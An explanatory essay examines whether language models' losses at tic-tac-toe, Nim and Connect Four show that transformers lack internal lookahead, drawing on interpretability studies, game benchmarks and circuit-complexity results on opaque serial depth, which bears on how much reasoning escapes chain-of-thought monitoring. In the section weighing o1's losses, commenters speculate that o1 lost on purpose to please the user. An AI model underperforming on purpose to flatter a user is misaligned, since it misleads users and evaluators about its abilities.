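# Do Failures on Easy Games Show That Transformers Lack Internal Lookahead?

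## Game trees, lookahead and the single forward pass

A neural network does internal lookahead when it represents future moves and uses that representation to choose its current one. "Internal" means that this happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and not in any text it writes. Researchers disagree about how much of this transformers do. The question matters because the transformer is the network design behind nearly all frontier AI systems, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). Part of the disagreement comes from games. Language models that do advanced mathematics have lost at tic-tac-toe, and some readers conclude that a system producing text one piece at a time cannot look ahead at all. To assess that inference, this section defines some terms from games and neural networks and works through one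 position to the end.

### One position, worked to the end

A position is the state of the board and whose turn it is. In chess, it also includes a few other facts, such as whether the king has moved. A ply is one move by one player. The game tree is the branching structure formed by the legal moves from a position, the legal moves from each resulting position, and so on down to the finished games.

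Number the squares 1 to 9, from top left to bottom right. X has opened in a corner, O has taken the centre, X has taken the opposite corner, and it is O's turn:

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

Six squares are empty, but the board is symmetrical about both diagonals, so O has only two distinct choices: a corner (3 or 7) or a side square (2, 4, 6 or 8). The corner looks better but loses. It looks better because it lies on three lines where a side square lies on two, it blocks two of the lines X could still complete, and it gives O two in a row. If O plays 3, it threatens to complete the diagonal at 7, so X has to play there. X then holds 1 and 7 with 4 empty, and 7 and 9 with 8 empty. This double threat is called a fork. O can block only one of the two lines, and X wins on the other.

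O can draw by playing a side square. If O plays 2, every later move is forced. O threatens to win at 8, so X takes 8 and threatens 7. O takes 7 and threatens 3, X takes 3 and threatens 6, O takes 6 and threatens 4, and X takes 4, which fills the board with no line completed.

Minimax turns this reasoning into a procedure. Score a finished game +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. Then work backward, assuming that each side always picks its best continuation. Writing $mP$ for the position that move $m$ produces from position $P$, the value of a position is

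$$v(P)=\begin{cases}\text{the final score} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_m v(mP) & \text{if X is to move}\\ \min_m v(mP) & \text{if O is to move.}\end{cases}$$

After O's corner move, four of X's five replies score −1 because they let O complete the diagonal, while the reply at 7 scores +1. X picks the maximum, so the corner is worth +1. The side square is worth 0. O picks the minimum, so it plays the side.

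Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described this way of working back from the end of the game and explained why no machine could finish it for chess. He estimated that there are $10^{120}$ variations, assuming about 30 legal moves at each turn and games of about 40 moves a side. He proposed stopping after a fixed number of moves and scoring the positions reached with an approximate formula, mostly a count of the pieces. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need this cutoff, since players can fill six empty squares in at most 720 orders.

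How far ahead a player looks still matters. If O's corner move is the first ply, X completes a line on the fourth. A player who looks two plies ahead sees a board on which nobody has won, and has to recognise the fork by sight to know that O is in trouble. A short-sighted player, who chooses a move by its immediate result and ignores the replies, takes the corner because it makes a threat.

### Four ways to find the side square

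Suppose a player, human or machine, gets this position right. That reveals rather little about how.

A player that makes the correct move may have memorised it rather than looked ahead. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing every chess position with its correct move, and dismissed it because chess has roughly $10^{43}$ positions. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position, so its dictionary would take up only a few pages.

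Or the player may follow a rule of thumb: when the opponent holds two opposite corners and you hold the centre, take a side. A dictionary entry specifies the whole board, but this rule depends on only three squares, so it also applies later in the game, where it can be wrong. Once O has played 2 and X has replied at 8, for example, O has to take the corner at 7. Children seem to play by rules like this. The experiments in *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) indicate that their strategies consist of rules, and that they add new rules one at a time. A child who had learned "corners are good" but not yet the exception would take a corner when the opponent holds two opposite ones, and lose.

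A rule can even produce perfect play. In Nim, where players take matches from several piles, the rule is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. A machine using this formula only has to test its own available moves, and Shannon reported that such a machine already existed. According to *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the formula is also the likely reason language models handle Nim more reliably than tic-tac-toe. So flawless play doesn't imply that the player has explored a game tree.

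In lookahead, the player uses a representation of future moves to choose the present one. Following a single line of play is enough. A player who considers square 2, follows the forced replies until the board is full, finds a draw and plays 2 has looked ahead, even without considering the corner. Search is lookahead that compares several lines of play. A player who searches finds that the corner leads to the fork and square 2 leads to a draw, and chooses the draw. Minimax over the whole tree is exhaustive search.

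The wrong move is as ambiguous as the right one. O might play the corner because the dictionary lacks an entry, because the rule "corners first" has no exception, because lookahead stopped after two plies, or because a correct search did not determine the move played. More games alone won't distinguish these explanations; the test must also vary. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) replaced X and O with random characters when testing language models on tic-tac-toe. A model that relies on a memorised string of text should play worse after that change, whereas one that calculates from lines and gaps should play as well as before, provided it can still tell whose mark is whose. But a model using a good rule of thumb would also play as well as before, so the test can only separate memorised text from the other explanations.

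### From a board in text to a move

Now suppose the player is a language model that receives the board above as text, with a request for O's move. Software first splits the text into tokens, which in current practice are common word segments and single characters (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and normally adds information about the token's place in the sequence.

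The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, has 96 of them (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small ordinary network, which processes the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their results to the vectors they started from, so later layers can build on earlier ones.

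Attention works by weighted averaging. For the token at hand the network computes a query vector $q$, and for each token in the context a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The weight on token $t$ is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the output is the sum of the values, $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. In the usual language model the context consists only of the current token and those before it. If the X in square 1 and the X in square 9 are separate tokens, some attention step has to bring them together before a later layer can compute anything that depends on both.

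After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in these probabilities. A separate decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. People also call short-sighted play greedy, but the decoding rule is independent of how far the network looks ahead. For example, a network could search the whole game tree internally and still have its moves picked by greedy decoding.

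The chosen token is added to the input, and the network runs again. "Autoregressive" means generating output this way, one token at a time, with each token conditioned on those before it. If the model has to reply with only a digit, it chooses the square in a single forward pass, and any consideration of the fork has to happen within that pass.

This changes when the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers usually call chain of thought. Writing the steps helps because information in a standard transformer moves only upward through the layers. Layer 10 at a new token can use what layer 9 computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 90 computed there. A result that first appears at layer 90 can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back as input. Once the model has written "if O takes 3, X takes 7 and threatens both 4 and 8",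 the next pass has the fork in its input and can use all its layers to work out what follows.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of steps. In a network with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ steps in one pass, and a longer prompt makes the computation wider but no deeper. When they erased the written reasoning of open models on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how heavily those models rely on their written reasoning. It doesn't show that a single pass could never solve the same problems, because nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach.

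The limit on how many steps a model can take without writing them down is called opaque serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest computation possible without interpretable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that, for a standard transformer, it is proportional to the number of layers. Such a limit must prevent lookahead beyond some depth, but that does not establish that it prevents looking four plies ahead on a nine-square board.

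Some transformers that play games choose a move without writing out any intermediate steps. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, maps a position to probabilities over the legal moves in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and any square can attend to any other. The full engine adds an ordinary search program, but researchers can remove it and study the network alone, which makes Leela convenient for investigating whether a network has lookahead that nobody programmed in.

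### What "cannot look ahead" might mean

People who say that transformers cannot look ahead may mean that the architecture rules it out, that ordinary training fails to produce it, that a particular model lacks it for a particular game, or that the model has it but its output doesn't reflect it. All four look the same on a scoresheet. If the architecture rules lookahead out, then no training produces it and no model has it. The converse doesn't hold, because a model can lack lookahead at tic-tac-toe while other models, or the same model in other games, have a great deal of it. A lost game bears most directly on the model that lost, and even there it doesn't show whether the model lacked lookahead or had it but chose the move some other way.

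The claim about the architecture requires a mathematical proof that no setting of the weights allows lookahead, and a single working counterexample refutes it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) supply a good candidate in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They took difficult chess puzzles that Leela's policy network solves and replaced some of its activations with those from a slightly altered board, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the player's following move would land sharply lowered the network's preference for the correct present move. This is evidence of lookahead in the sense above, but not of search, because they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that it considers several. Leela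 is not a language model, so the result is stronger evidence against a limit on transformers in general than against a limit on those that read and write text from left to right.

The claim about ordinary training can be tested through controlled training runs and by looking inside models that nobody trained to look ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked inside Qwen-3, a family of ordinary language models, using tasks that involve no opponent. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Among the sizes whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did so reliably. When they switched off the internal features that represent the coming word, performance on the "an" cases fell. So ordinary training does produce some planning, at least over a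 word or two. In rhyming couplets, where the target word is a whole line away, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

Showing that a model has no lookahead in a particular game requires testing that model on that game, using both its choices across many positions and its activations. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) extracts a game tree from a language model's written reasoning, then compares how well the model's moves fit a player that uses the full tree, a short-sighted player, and one that ignores the tree. This gives evidence about the use of written lookahead, but internal lookahead needs separate tests. Researchers usually test activations with a probe, a small model trained to extract a particular fact from them. Hanna and Ameisen warn against relying on probes alone. A model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has perfectly predictable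 future tokens without needing to plan, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe extracts. A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the information may be present in a form the probe cannot extract.

To show that a network looks ahead even when its output doesn't reflect it, one has to find the right move inside the network and show that later layers discard it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did this with Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They read out the network's preferred move after every layer and found thousands of puzzles, including some checkmates in two, in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave qualitatively similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the lookahead was still running. Late layers had shifted the choice toward safer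 moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against that preference, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

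## The easy games language models lose, and what is inferred from them

Some mistakes that lose games of tic-tac-toe have nothing to do with looking ahead. The table sorts mistakes by how many plies a player must consider to avoid them, counting the player's own move as the first.

| Mistake | Plies to consider |
|---|---|
| Illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square | none |
| Missed win: the player could complete a line but moves elsewhere | 1 |
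| Missed block: the opponent can complete a line next, and the player doesn't stop it | 2 |
| Missed fork: the player could make a double threat but doesn't | 3 |
| Allowed fork: the player lets the opponent make a double threat | 4 |

A player can avoid the first two failures without considering the opponent's reply, so only the other three can count as evidence against lookahead. Even those are ambiguous, because a rule like "fill the gap when the opponent has two in a row" prevents missed blocks without any lookahead. A win rate alone does not separate the five kinds of failure.

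### Games from 2024 and 2025

*Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) tested four OpenAI models at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four against a program that moves at random. The models always went first. They saw the board drawn in text characters and had to answer with only coordinates, so they could not reason in writing. In tic-tac-toe, an illegal move lost the game.

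At its best setting, GPT-4o won 92% of its tic-tac-toe games, GPT-4 won 77% and GPT-3.5 won 53%. Minimax won 99.6% against the same opponent. In Connect Four, the two stronger models peaked at 80%. Carvalho and colleagues report that the models failed to block the opponent's winning moves and to play their own. GPT-3.5 often lost by choosing the middle row when the square was already taken. So the models could have avoided a good part of these failures without lookahead.

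The scores also varied a lot with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. GPT-4o-mini won 10% of its tic-tac-toe games at temperature zero and 59% at 0.5. At zero the models played deterministically, so they repeated the same bad reply whenever a common position came up, and a long series of games gives much less evidence than its length suggests.

The same models could talk about strategy well. When Carvalho and colleagues asked how to play optimally, GPT-4 advised opening in a corner and, if the opponent takes the centre, playing the opposite corner, which is how X sets the trap in the position worked through above. Somani (2024) noticed a similar mismatch in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which seemed to understand the game and analyse positions properly but lost every game to Somani.

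The best-known losses are from games that RohanS, a writer on the forum LessWrong, played against o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. RohanS used the same strategy repeatedly in a single chat and won every time. When encouraged to try something new, o1 seemed to move at random or chose mirror images of moves that had already failed. In the last game, it finally defended correctly. RohanS then made another fork to see what would happen, and o1 conceded even though it could have won at once by completing a column. By the table above, this last failure is a missed win and so isn't evidence about lookahead, but the earlier losses to forks may be.

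### Single positions instead of whole games

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes more carefully. Each of its 412 questions lists the moves so far in words and asks for the best next one. About a quarter use ordinary tic-tac-toe. The rest use three variants: two boards that share a column, two adjacent cubes on which four marks in one plane win, and a five-by-five grid on which four stones in a small square win. In every question, the right answer wins at once, blocks a win or makes a fork.

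Mishra and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, taking 16 answers per question. On average, the models scored 41 percentage points lower on these questions than on MATH 500, a set of high-school problems, and 5 points lower than on the harder AIME 2024. They call this a "fundamental shortcoming". But on ordinary tic-tac-toe the models scored about 9 points higher than on AIME, so the deficit against AIME comes from the unfamiliar boards. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that answered each question once, got 88.9% on ordinary tic-tac-toe and 58.9% on the cubes.

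On three of the four games, the models did best at immediate wins, worse at blocks and worst at forks. Either short-sighted play or lookahead that makes mistakes would produce this pattern. A player who gets each ply right 90% of the time would get two plies right 81% of the time and three plies 73%. On the cubes, accuracy was equally low for all three kinds of question. A model that misses a win one move away there probably has trouble working out which corners lie in the same plane, which would also make it miss blocks and forks.

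The scoring of forks has a problem of its own. If there is nothing to win or block, Mishra and colleagues accept only moves that make a fork immediately. In one of their example questions, with W for White and B for Black, it is White's turn:

```
 W | B | B
---+---+---
 4 | 5 | 6
---+---+---
 7 | W | 9
```

The accepted answers are 7 and 9, but 4 also wins. It threatens a win at 7, so Black has to play there, which threatens a win at 5. White blocks at 5 and threatens both 6 and 9. A model that looked five plies ahead and chose this line would get no credit. It is unclear how often this happens across the benchmark, but some of the "missed forks" may be slower wins.

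### What the 2026 models still lose

The most recent of these results come from *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, in which Rada and Lisý tested nine models. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, each model played 100 games against each of three opponents, moving first in half of them. One opponent moved at random and one used minimax. The third used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing out many random games from it. With 1,000 simulations, it plays well but makes occasional mistakes.

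The table divides tic-tac-toe games played by six of the models into draws, losses and games that ended in an invalid move. A draw is the best possible result against perfect play.

| Model | Against Monte Carlo | Against minimax |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 75 / 23 / 2 | 76 / 22 / 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68 / 9 / 23 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 / 7 / 0 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98 / 2 / 0 | 91 / 9 / 0 |
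| GPT-5.4 | 96 / 3 / 0 (and one win) | 96 / 4 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

For most models the choice of opponent made no consistent difference. The clear exception was GPT-OSS 120B, which did worse against the weaker opponent, the Monte Carlo player. Rada and Lisý suggest that perfect play leads through standard positions, whereas that player's mistakes lead to unusual ones that the training data may cover poorly. They think this hurt both the model's strategy and its ability to produce valid moves. The results support only the claim about valid moves, since invalid moves rose from 8 to 23 while losses on the board fell from 12 to 9.

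Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe on a magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. Another version hides the pattern further by adding five to every number. In that version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries, yet it chose an optimal move 99% of the time, compared with 96% in the ordinary game. When the same rules were presented as a story about crossing a river, its rate of optimal moves fell to 70%. They conclude that the errors arise from reasoning during play and that faulty recall of familiar positions can't fully explain them, which is a weaker claim than that the models cannot search.

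The old failures have mostly disappeared in the strongest models. The three in the top tier (the last three in the table) made no invalid moves at tic-tac-toe, and each won all 50 winnable games of Nim against minimax. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 still lose at tic-tac-toe now and then, and smaller models lose regularly. At Connect Four, however, the same three models each played ten games against a Monte Carlo player with 5,000 simulations and lost all thirty, making about ten moves per game on average. Rada and Lisý report only the results and lengths of these games, so we don't know whether the models missed simple blocks or something deeper, or how newer models would do.

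All nine models could reason in writing, and they did so at length. GPT-5 nano produced about 7,200 tokens per move and still chose wrongly in 12% of the positions where a wrong move was possible. These results measure a model together with its written reasoning, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's draws are no evidence of *internal* lookahead, and GPT-5 nano's losses mean that its written reasoning failed too. The coordinates-only games of Carvalho and colleagues come closer to testing what a model does without written reasoning, but they used a random opponent, which seldom sets a fork.

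### From losing to "cannot search"

The argument from these games to an incapacity goes roughly like this:

1. The game is tiny.
2. The model knows the rules.
3. Searching the game tree would find the right move.
4. The model plays a wrong move.
5. Therefore the model cannot search.

Few people say outright that these failures show transformers lack internal lookahead. King (2023), in *GPT-4 is bad at strategic thinking*, came fairly close. GPT-4 had failed at Connect Four and at Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, and had misplayed a chess variant that King made up on the spot. King inferred that it had learned "a rudimentary chess engine" and was not applying general strategic reasoning. In the replies, a commenter called nem went further and guessed that GPT had "no consistent ability to run any sort of minimax", even one turn ahead. Another, roystgnr, blamed having to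 answer in a single forward pass. A third, harfe, agreed that some kinds of thinking ahead are hard in one pass but held that GPT-4 "likely does a lot of thinking ahead" there. Harfe thought the problem was that the games were unfamiliar, since one move and one reply in Connect Four already give 49 possibilities and only experience with a game teaches a player which few to consider.

Among researchers, scepticism about whether language models can plan is associated with Subbarao Kambhampati's group. Mishra and colleagues cite two of the group's 2024 papers, including *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRMs are large reasoning models), as evidence that even reasoning models fall short at planning. Those papers concern planning and scheduling problems, so they support a general doubt about planning more than the argument from games.

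Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, quoted the o1 games as one of many failures, but concluded instead that the models don't generalise from what they have learned. Sotala denied that such tasks are impossible in principle for current models and expected a little training to fix each of them. Sotala was initially 70% confident that reasoning models would not change this conclusion, but lowered that to at most 30% after discussing longer reasoning training with commenters. One reply said it was "very difficult to distinguish" a fundamental incapacity from unreliability that will keep improving.

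The argument isn't valid as written, because a player who can search but doesn't on this move satisfies premises 1 to 4. The conclusion requires another premise, that a model able to search always does so when it plays and acts on the result. Most of the rival explanations imply that this unstated premise is false, but critics also dispute each of the stated premises.

Premise 1 fails for Connect Four, the only game the strongest models still lose badly. Rada and Lisý scored individual moves in the smaller games but not in Connect Four, because its game tree is so large.

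Premise 2 is doubtful for some of the older models. King said in the comments that GPT-4 did not seem to understand the goal of any of the games, although it could explain them. If so, its losses are weak evidence about its ability to search, because a player can't search for a winning move without knowing what counts as winning.

Premise 3 assumes that the search starts from the right position. Even a perfect search can return a losing move if it starts from a misread board. One reply to RohanS suggested that language models may not have a good grasp of what a diagonal is, but the commenter became less sure that this was the problem after trying a stronger version of o1.

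Premise 4 treats the move played as the model's own choice. Another reply asked whether random sampling caused the bad moves, since the network could rate the right move highest and the software could still pick a different one. The older results give little support to this as a general explanation, because GPT-4o won 50% of its games at temperature zero and 92% at 0.5.

The remaining explanations all cast doubt on the hidden premise. The model may not be trying to win. Several people in the thread wondered whether o1 was losing to please the user, though one who asked it to play optimally got a loss and a draw. Earlier losses may also lead to later ones. A longer reply to RohanS argued that a base model, one trained only to continue text, would treat each loss in the chat as evidence that it is imitating a bad player, and would keep playing like one. The writer expected this to affect chat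 assistants less. Or the model may have learned to look ahead only in games with plenty of training data, such as chess, in which case a loss at Connect Four would show a gap in what it has learned.

In at least one clear case, a model had a method and didn't use it. Sotala gave Claude 3.7 a sliding-block puzzle and got an answer with illegal moves. When Sotala began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle again, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The program did the search, so this isn't evidence of internal lookahead, but it does show that the first failure didn't mean Claude had no way to solve the puzzle.

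### How much one loss should count

If a model with lookahead would often lose anyway, a loss is weak evidence that it has none. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Writing $N$ for "no lookahead" and $L$ for "lookahead",

$$\frac{P(N\mid\text{loss})}{P(L\mid\text{loss})}=\frac{P(N)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid N)}{P(\text{loss}\mid L)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. As a made-up example, suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a model without lookahead loses 90% of its games against an opponent who sets forks. If a model with lookahead loses only 5%, the ratio is 18, and a single loss raises the probability of "no lookahead" from 50% to 95%. The argument seems to rely on a high ratio like this one. But if a model with lookahead misreads the board or fails to use its lookahead so often that it loses 60% of its games, the ratio is 1.5, and the same loss raises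 the probability only to 60%.

With that second set of numbers, a draw is the more informative result. A model without lookahead draws 10% of its games and one with it draws 40%, so a draw favours lookahead by four to one. (A model with a good stock of rules would also draw often, which shrinks this advantage.)

Repeated losses add less evidence when they share a cause. RohanS beat o1 repeatedly with the same strategy in the same chat, so if o1 misread a diagonal in the first game, it probably misread it in the others too. At the extreme, the whole series counts as one loss, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, whereas ten independent losses would multiply to about 58, which is strong evidence.

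Losses to forks are stronger evidence of missing lookahead when the same model, on the same kind of board, takes every immediate win and makes every block. Misreading the board or a tendency to please the user would spoil some of those easy moves too, so neither explains the pattern well. Results on the three two-dimensional games in TTT-Bench trend toward this pattern. The o1 games don't fit the pattern, because they end with a player conceding a position it could have won in one move.

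## What a network of fixed depth can compute in principle

Showing that the transformer architecture rules out lookahead would require a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights, and complexity theory has tools for such proofs. Complexity theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit and study how many of its operations must run in sequence.

### Circuit depth

A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, without loops. Each gate applies a simple operation to the values on its incoming wires. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

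With gates that add two numbers at a time, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding pairs in parallel, then pairing the sums until one remains, takes three. For any operation where the grouping doesn't matter, two-input gates can combine $n$ values in $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but very few sequential steps. Attention sums over more tokens, but doubling their number adds only one sequential step to each sum if the additions are done in parallel.

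Theorists often allow gates with any number of inputs, and then even this slow growth disappears. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if it stores each number with about $\log n$ bits. Constant depth is less restrictive than it sounds. He et al., who build on this result, list counting, sorting, multiplication and division among the problems in TC⁰.

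With a constant number of bits per number, a forward pass falls into the smaller class AC⁰, which has no majority gates and provably can't compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) lists parity as one of Hahn's 2020 examples of what constant-depth transformers cannot recognise.

### Planning, and minimax as a circuit

The next class above TC⁰ is NC¹, the problems that two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to $\log n$. NC allows a depth of any fixed power of $\log n$, and P contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that any two of them differ.

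Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this to planning through a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and rewards, and planning means finding the actions with the highest expected total reward. This problem is P-complete, which means that it belongs to P and every problem in P reduces to it (*Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees*, 2026). If low-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in P, but they can't if NC ≠ P, as is conjectured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

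Exact minimax over a graph of positions in a two-player game is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P, when the graph is the input. The textbook P-complete problem is to compute the output of a given circuit, and *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) notes that it stays P-complete for a restricted kind of monotone circuit (monotone circuits have no NOT gates). An OR gate outputs the maximum of its inputs and an AND gate the minimum, so evaluating a monotone circuit is minimax with gates as positions, where one player moves at the OR gates and the other at the AND gates.

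Writing the game out as a full tree makes the problem shallower. The tree has a separate copy of a position for every order of moves that reaches it, which makes it a Boolean formula, and evaluating Boolean formulas is in NC¹. But the tree can be exponentially larger than the graph, so the reduction in depth may require a much larger input.

All of these results concern whether a network can answer correctly on every input as inputs grow without limit. A network that cannot do this could still play most positions correctly, or every position on a board of one particular size.

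### Do the conjectures still stand?

The depth results rest on two conjectures, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and NC ≠ P. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a reason to trust conjectures in complexity theory less when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response. He raised it to 96% after both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in late November.

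Neither event affects the depth results, which don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He and colleagues still listed TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as open in September 2026. On 24 November Lance Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the new proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as a proof of either conjecture would have to. So nobody has proved or refuted either conjecture.

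A proof that transformers cannot search looks distant. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains that researchers have no lower bound for an explicit problem against TC⁰ circuits beyond a small constant depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends a depth-three bound from threshold gates to sigmoid gates, a smoother type of neuron, but that bound is only about $n^{1.5}$ gates. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains the difficulty using neural networks, saying that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that "every possible set of weights" fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. A proof about transformers would have the same general form but cover a narrower class of machines.

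There is one limit that needs no conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with $L$ layers fails at a task that chains $L$ functions, each applied to the result of the one before, whenever

$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the prompt length. The catch is the exponent. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, the guarantee of failure begins at prompts of about $10^{10^{34.4}}$ tokens. It has no bearing on any prompt that anyone could write.

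### Counting steps in a real model

For actual numbers one has to count the steps in a particular network, which is what opaque serial depth is for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with the depth of the function $f_\theta$ that a network with weights $\theta$ computes:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C}\mathrm{Length}(P).$$

The minimum is over all circuits $C$ that compute $f_\theta$ and have size polynomial in the number of parameters. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication, max or min, or it may apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. The size limit excludes enormous lookup tables, which can compute any function of $n$ inputs in depth about $n$.

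Opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any stretch of computation between points treated as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these points are the input and output tokens, so each token of written reasoning restarts the count.

Multiplying a vector of length $D$ by a weight matrix takes one step for the multiplications and about $\log_2 D$ steps for the additions. Attention also sums over the $T$ tokens in the context, which takes $\log_2 T$ steps. Each layer contains a fixed number of these operations, and the layers run in sequence, so a network with $L$ layers has an opaque serial depth of $O(L(\log T+\log D))$, where the $O$ hides a constant factor.

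Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and vectors of length 1,152, so each sum over a vector takes 11 steps. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole context of $T$ tokens, and each takes $151+2\log_2 T$ steps. Turning tokens into vectors at the start, and normalising and producing the output at the end, add 48 steps. The total is $4370+8\log_2 T$ steps, so doubling the context adds eight steps, and the total at the maximum context of 32,768 tokens is 4,490.

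| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds because Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in one circuit that computes the function, while depth is defined by the shallowest such circuit, which is generally intractable to find. Their automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher for the same models, only because it misses simplifications such as folding one addition into a larger sum. The true depths could be far below both sets of figures.

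If a computation needs more than 4,490 successive steps in every circuit of reasonable size, the upper bound implies that Gemma 3 1B can't do it in one pass. But the model may still be unable to do a computation that needs fewer steps, because many of the 4,490 are sums and normalisations that the architecture performs in a fixed order and that can't be reassigned to, say, comparing chess moves. Showing that the architecture can play a game therefore requires constructing a network that plays it.

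### Serial tasks without written reasoning

He and colleagues ask how well any transformer could do on a task without the content of its written reasoning. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it, and call a task serial if its ceiling stays below 100%. (They also distinguish degrees of seriality, the most extreme being tasks where the ceiling is no better than guessing.)

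Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, and we replace that text with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. What remains is a constant number of forward passes. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, and a constant number of these in a row is still a constant-depth circuit. Their theorem therefore shows that the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for constant-depth circuits on that task, however the model was trained. This result relies on no conjecture, though determining the ceiling for a given task does.

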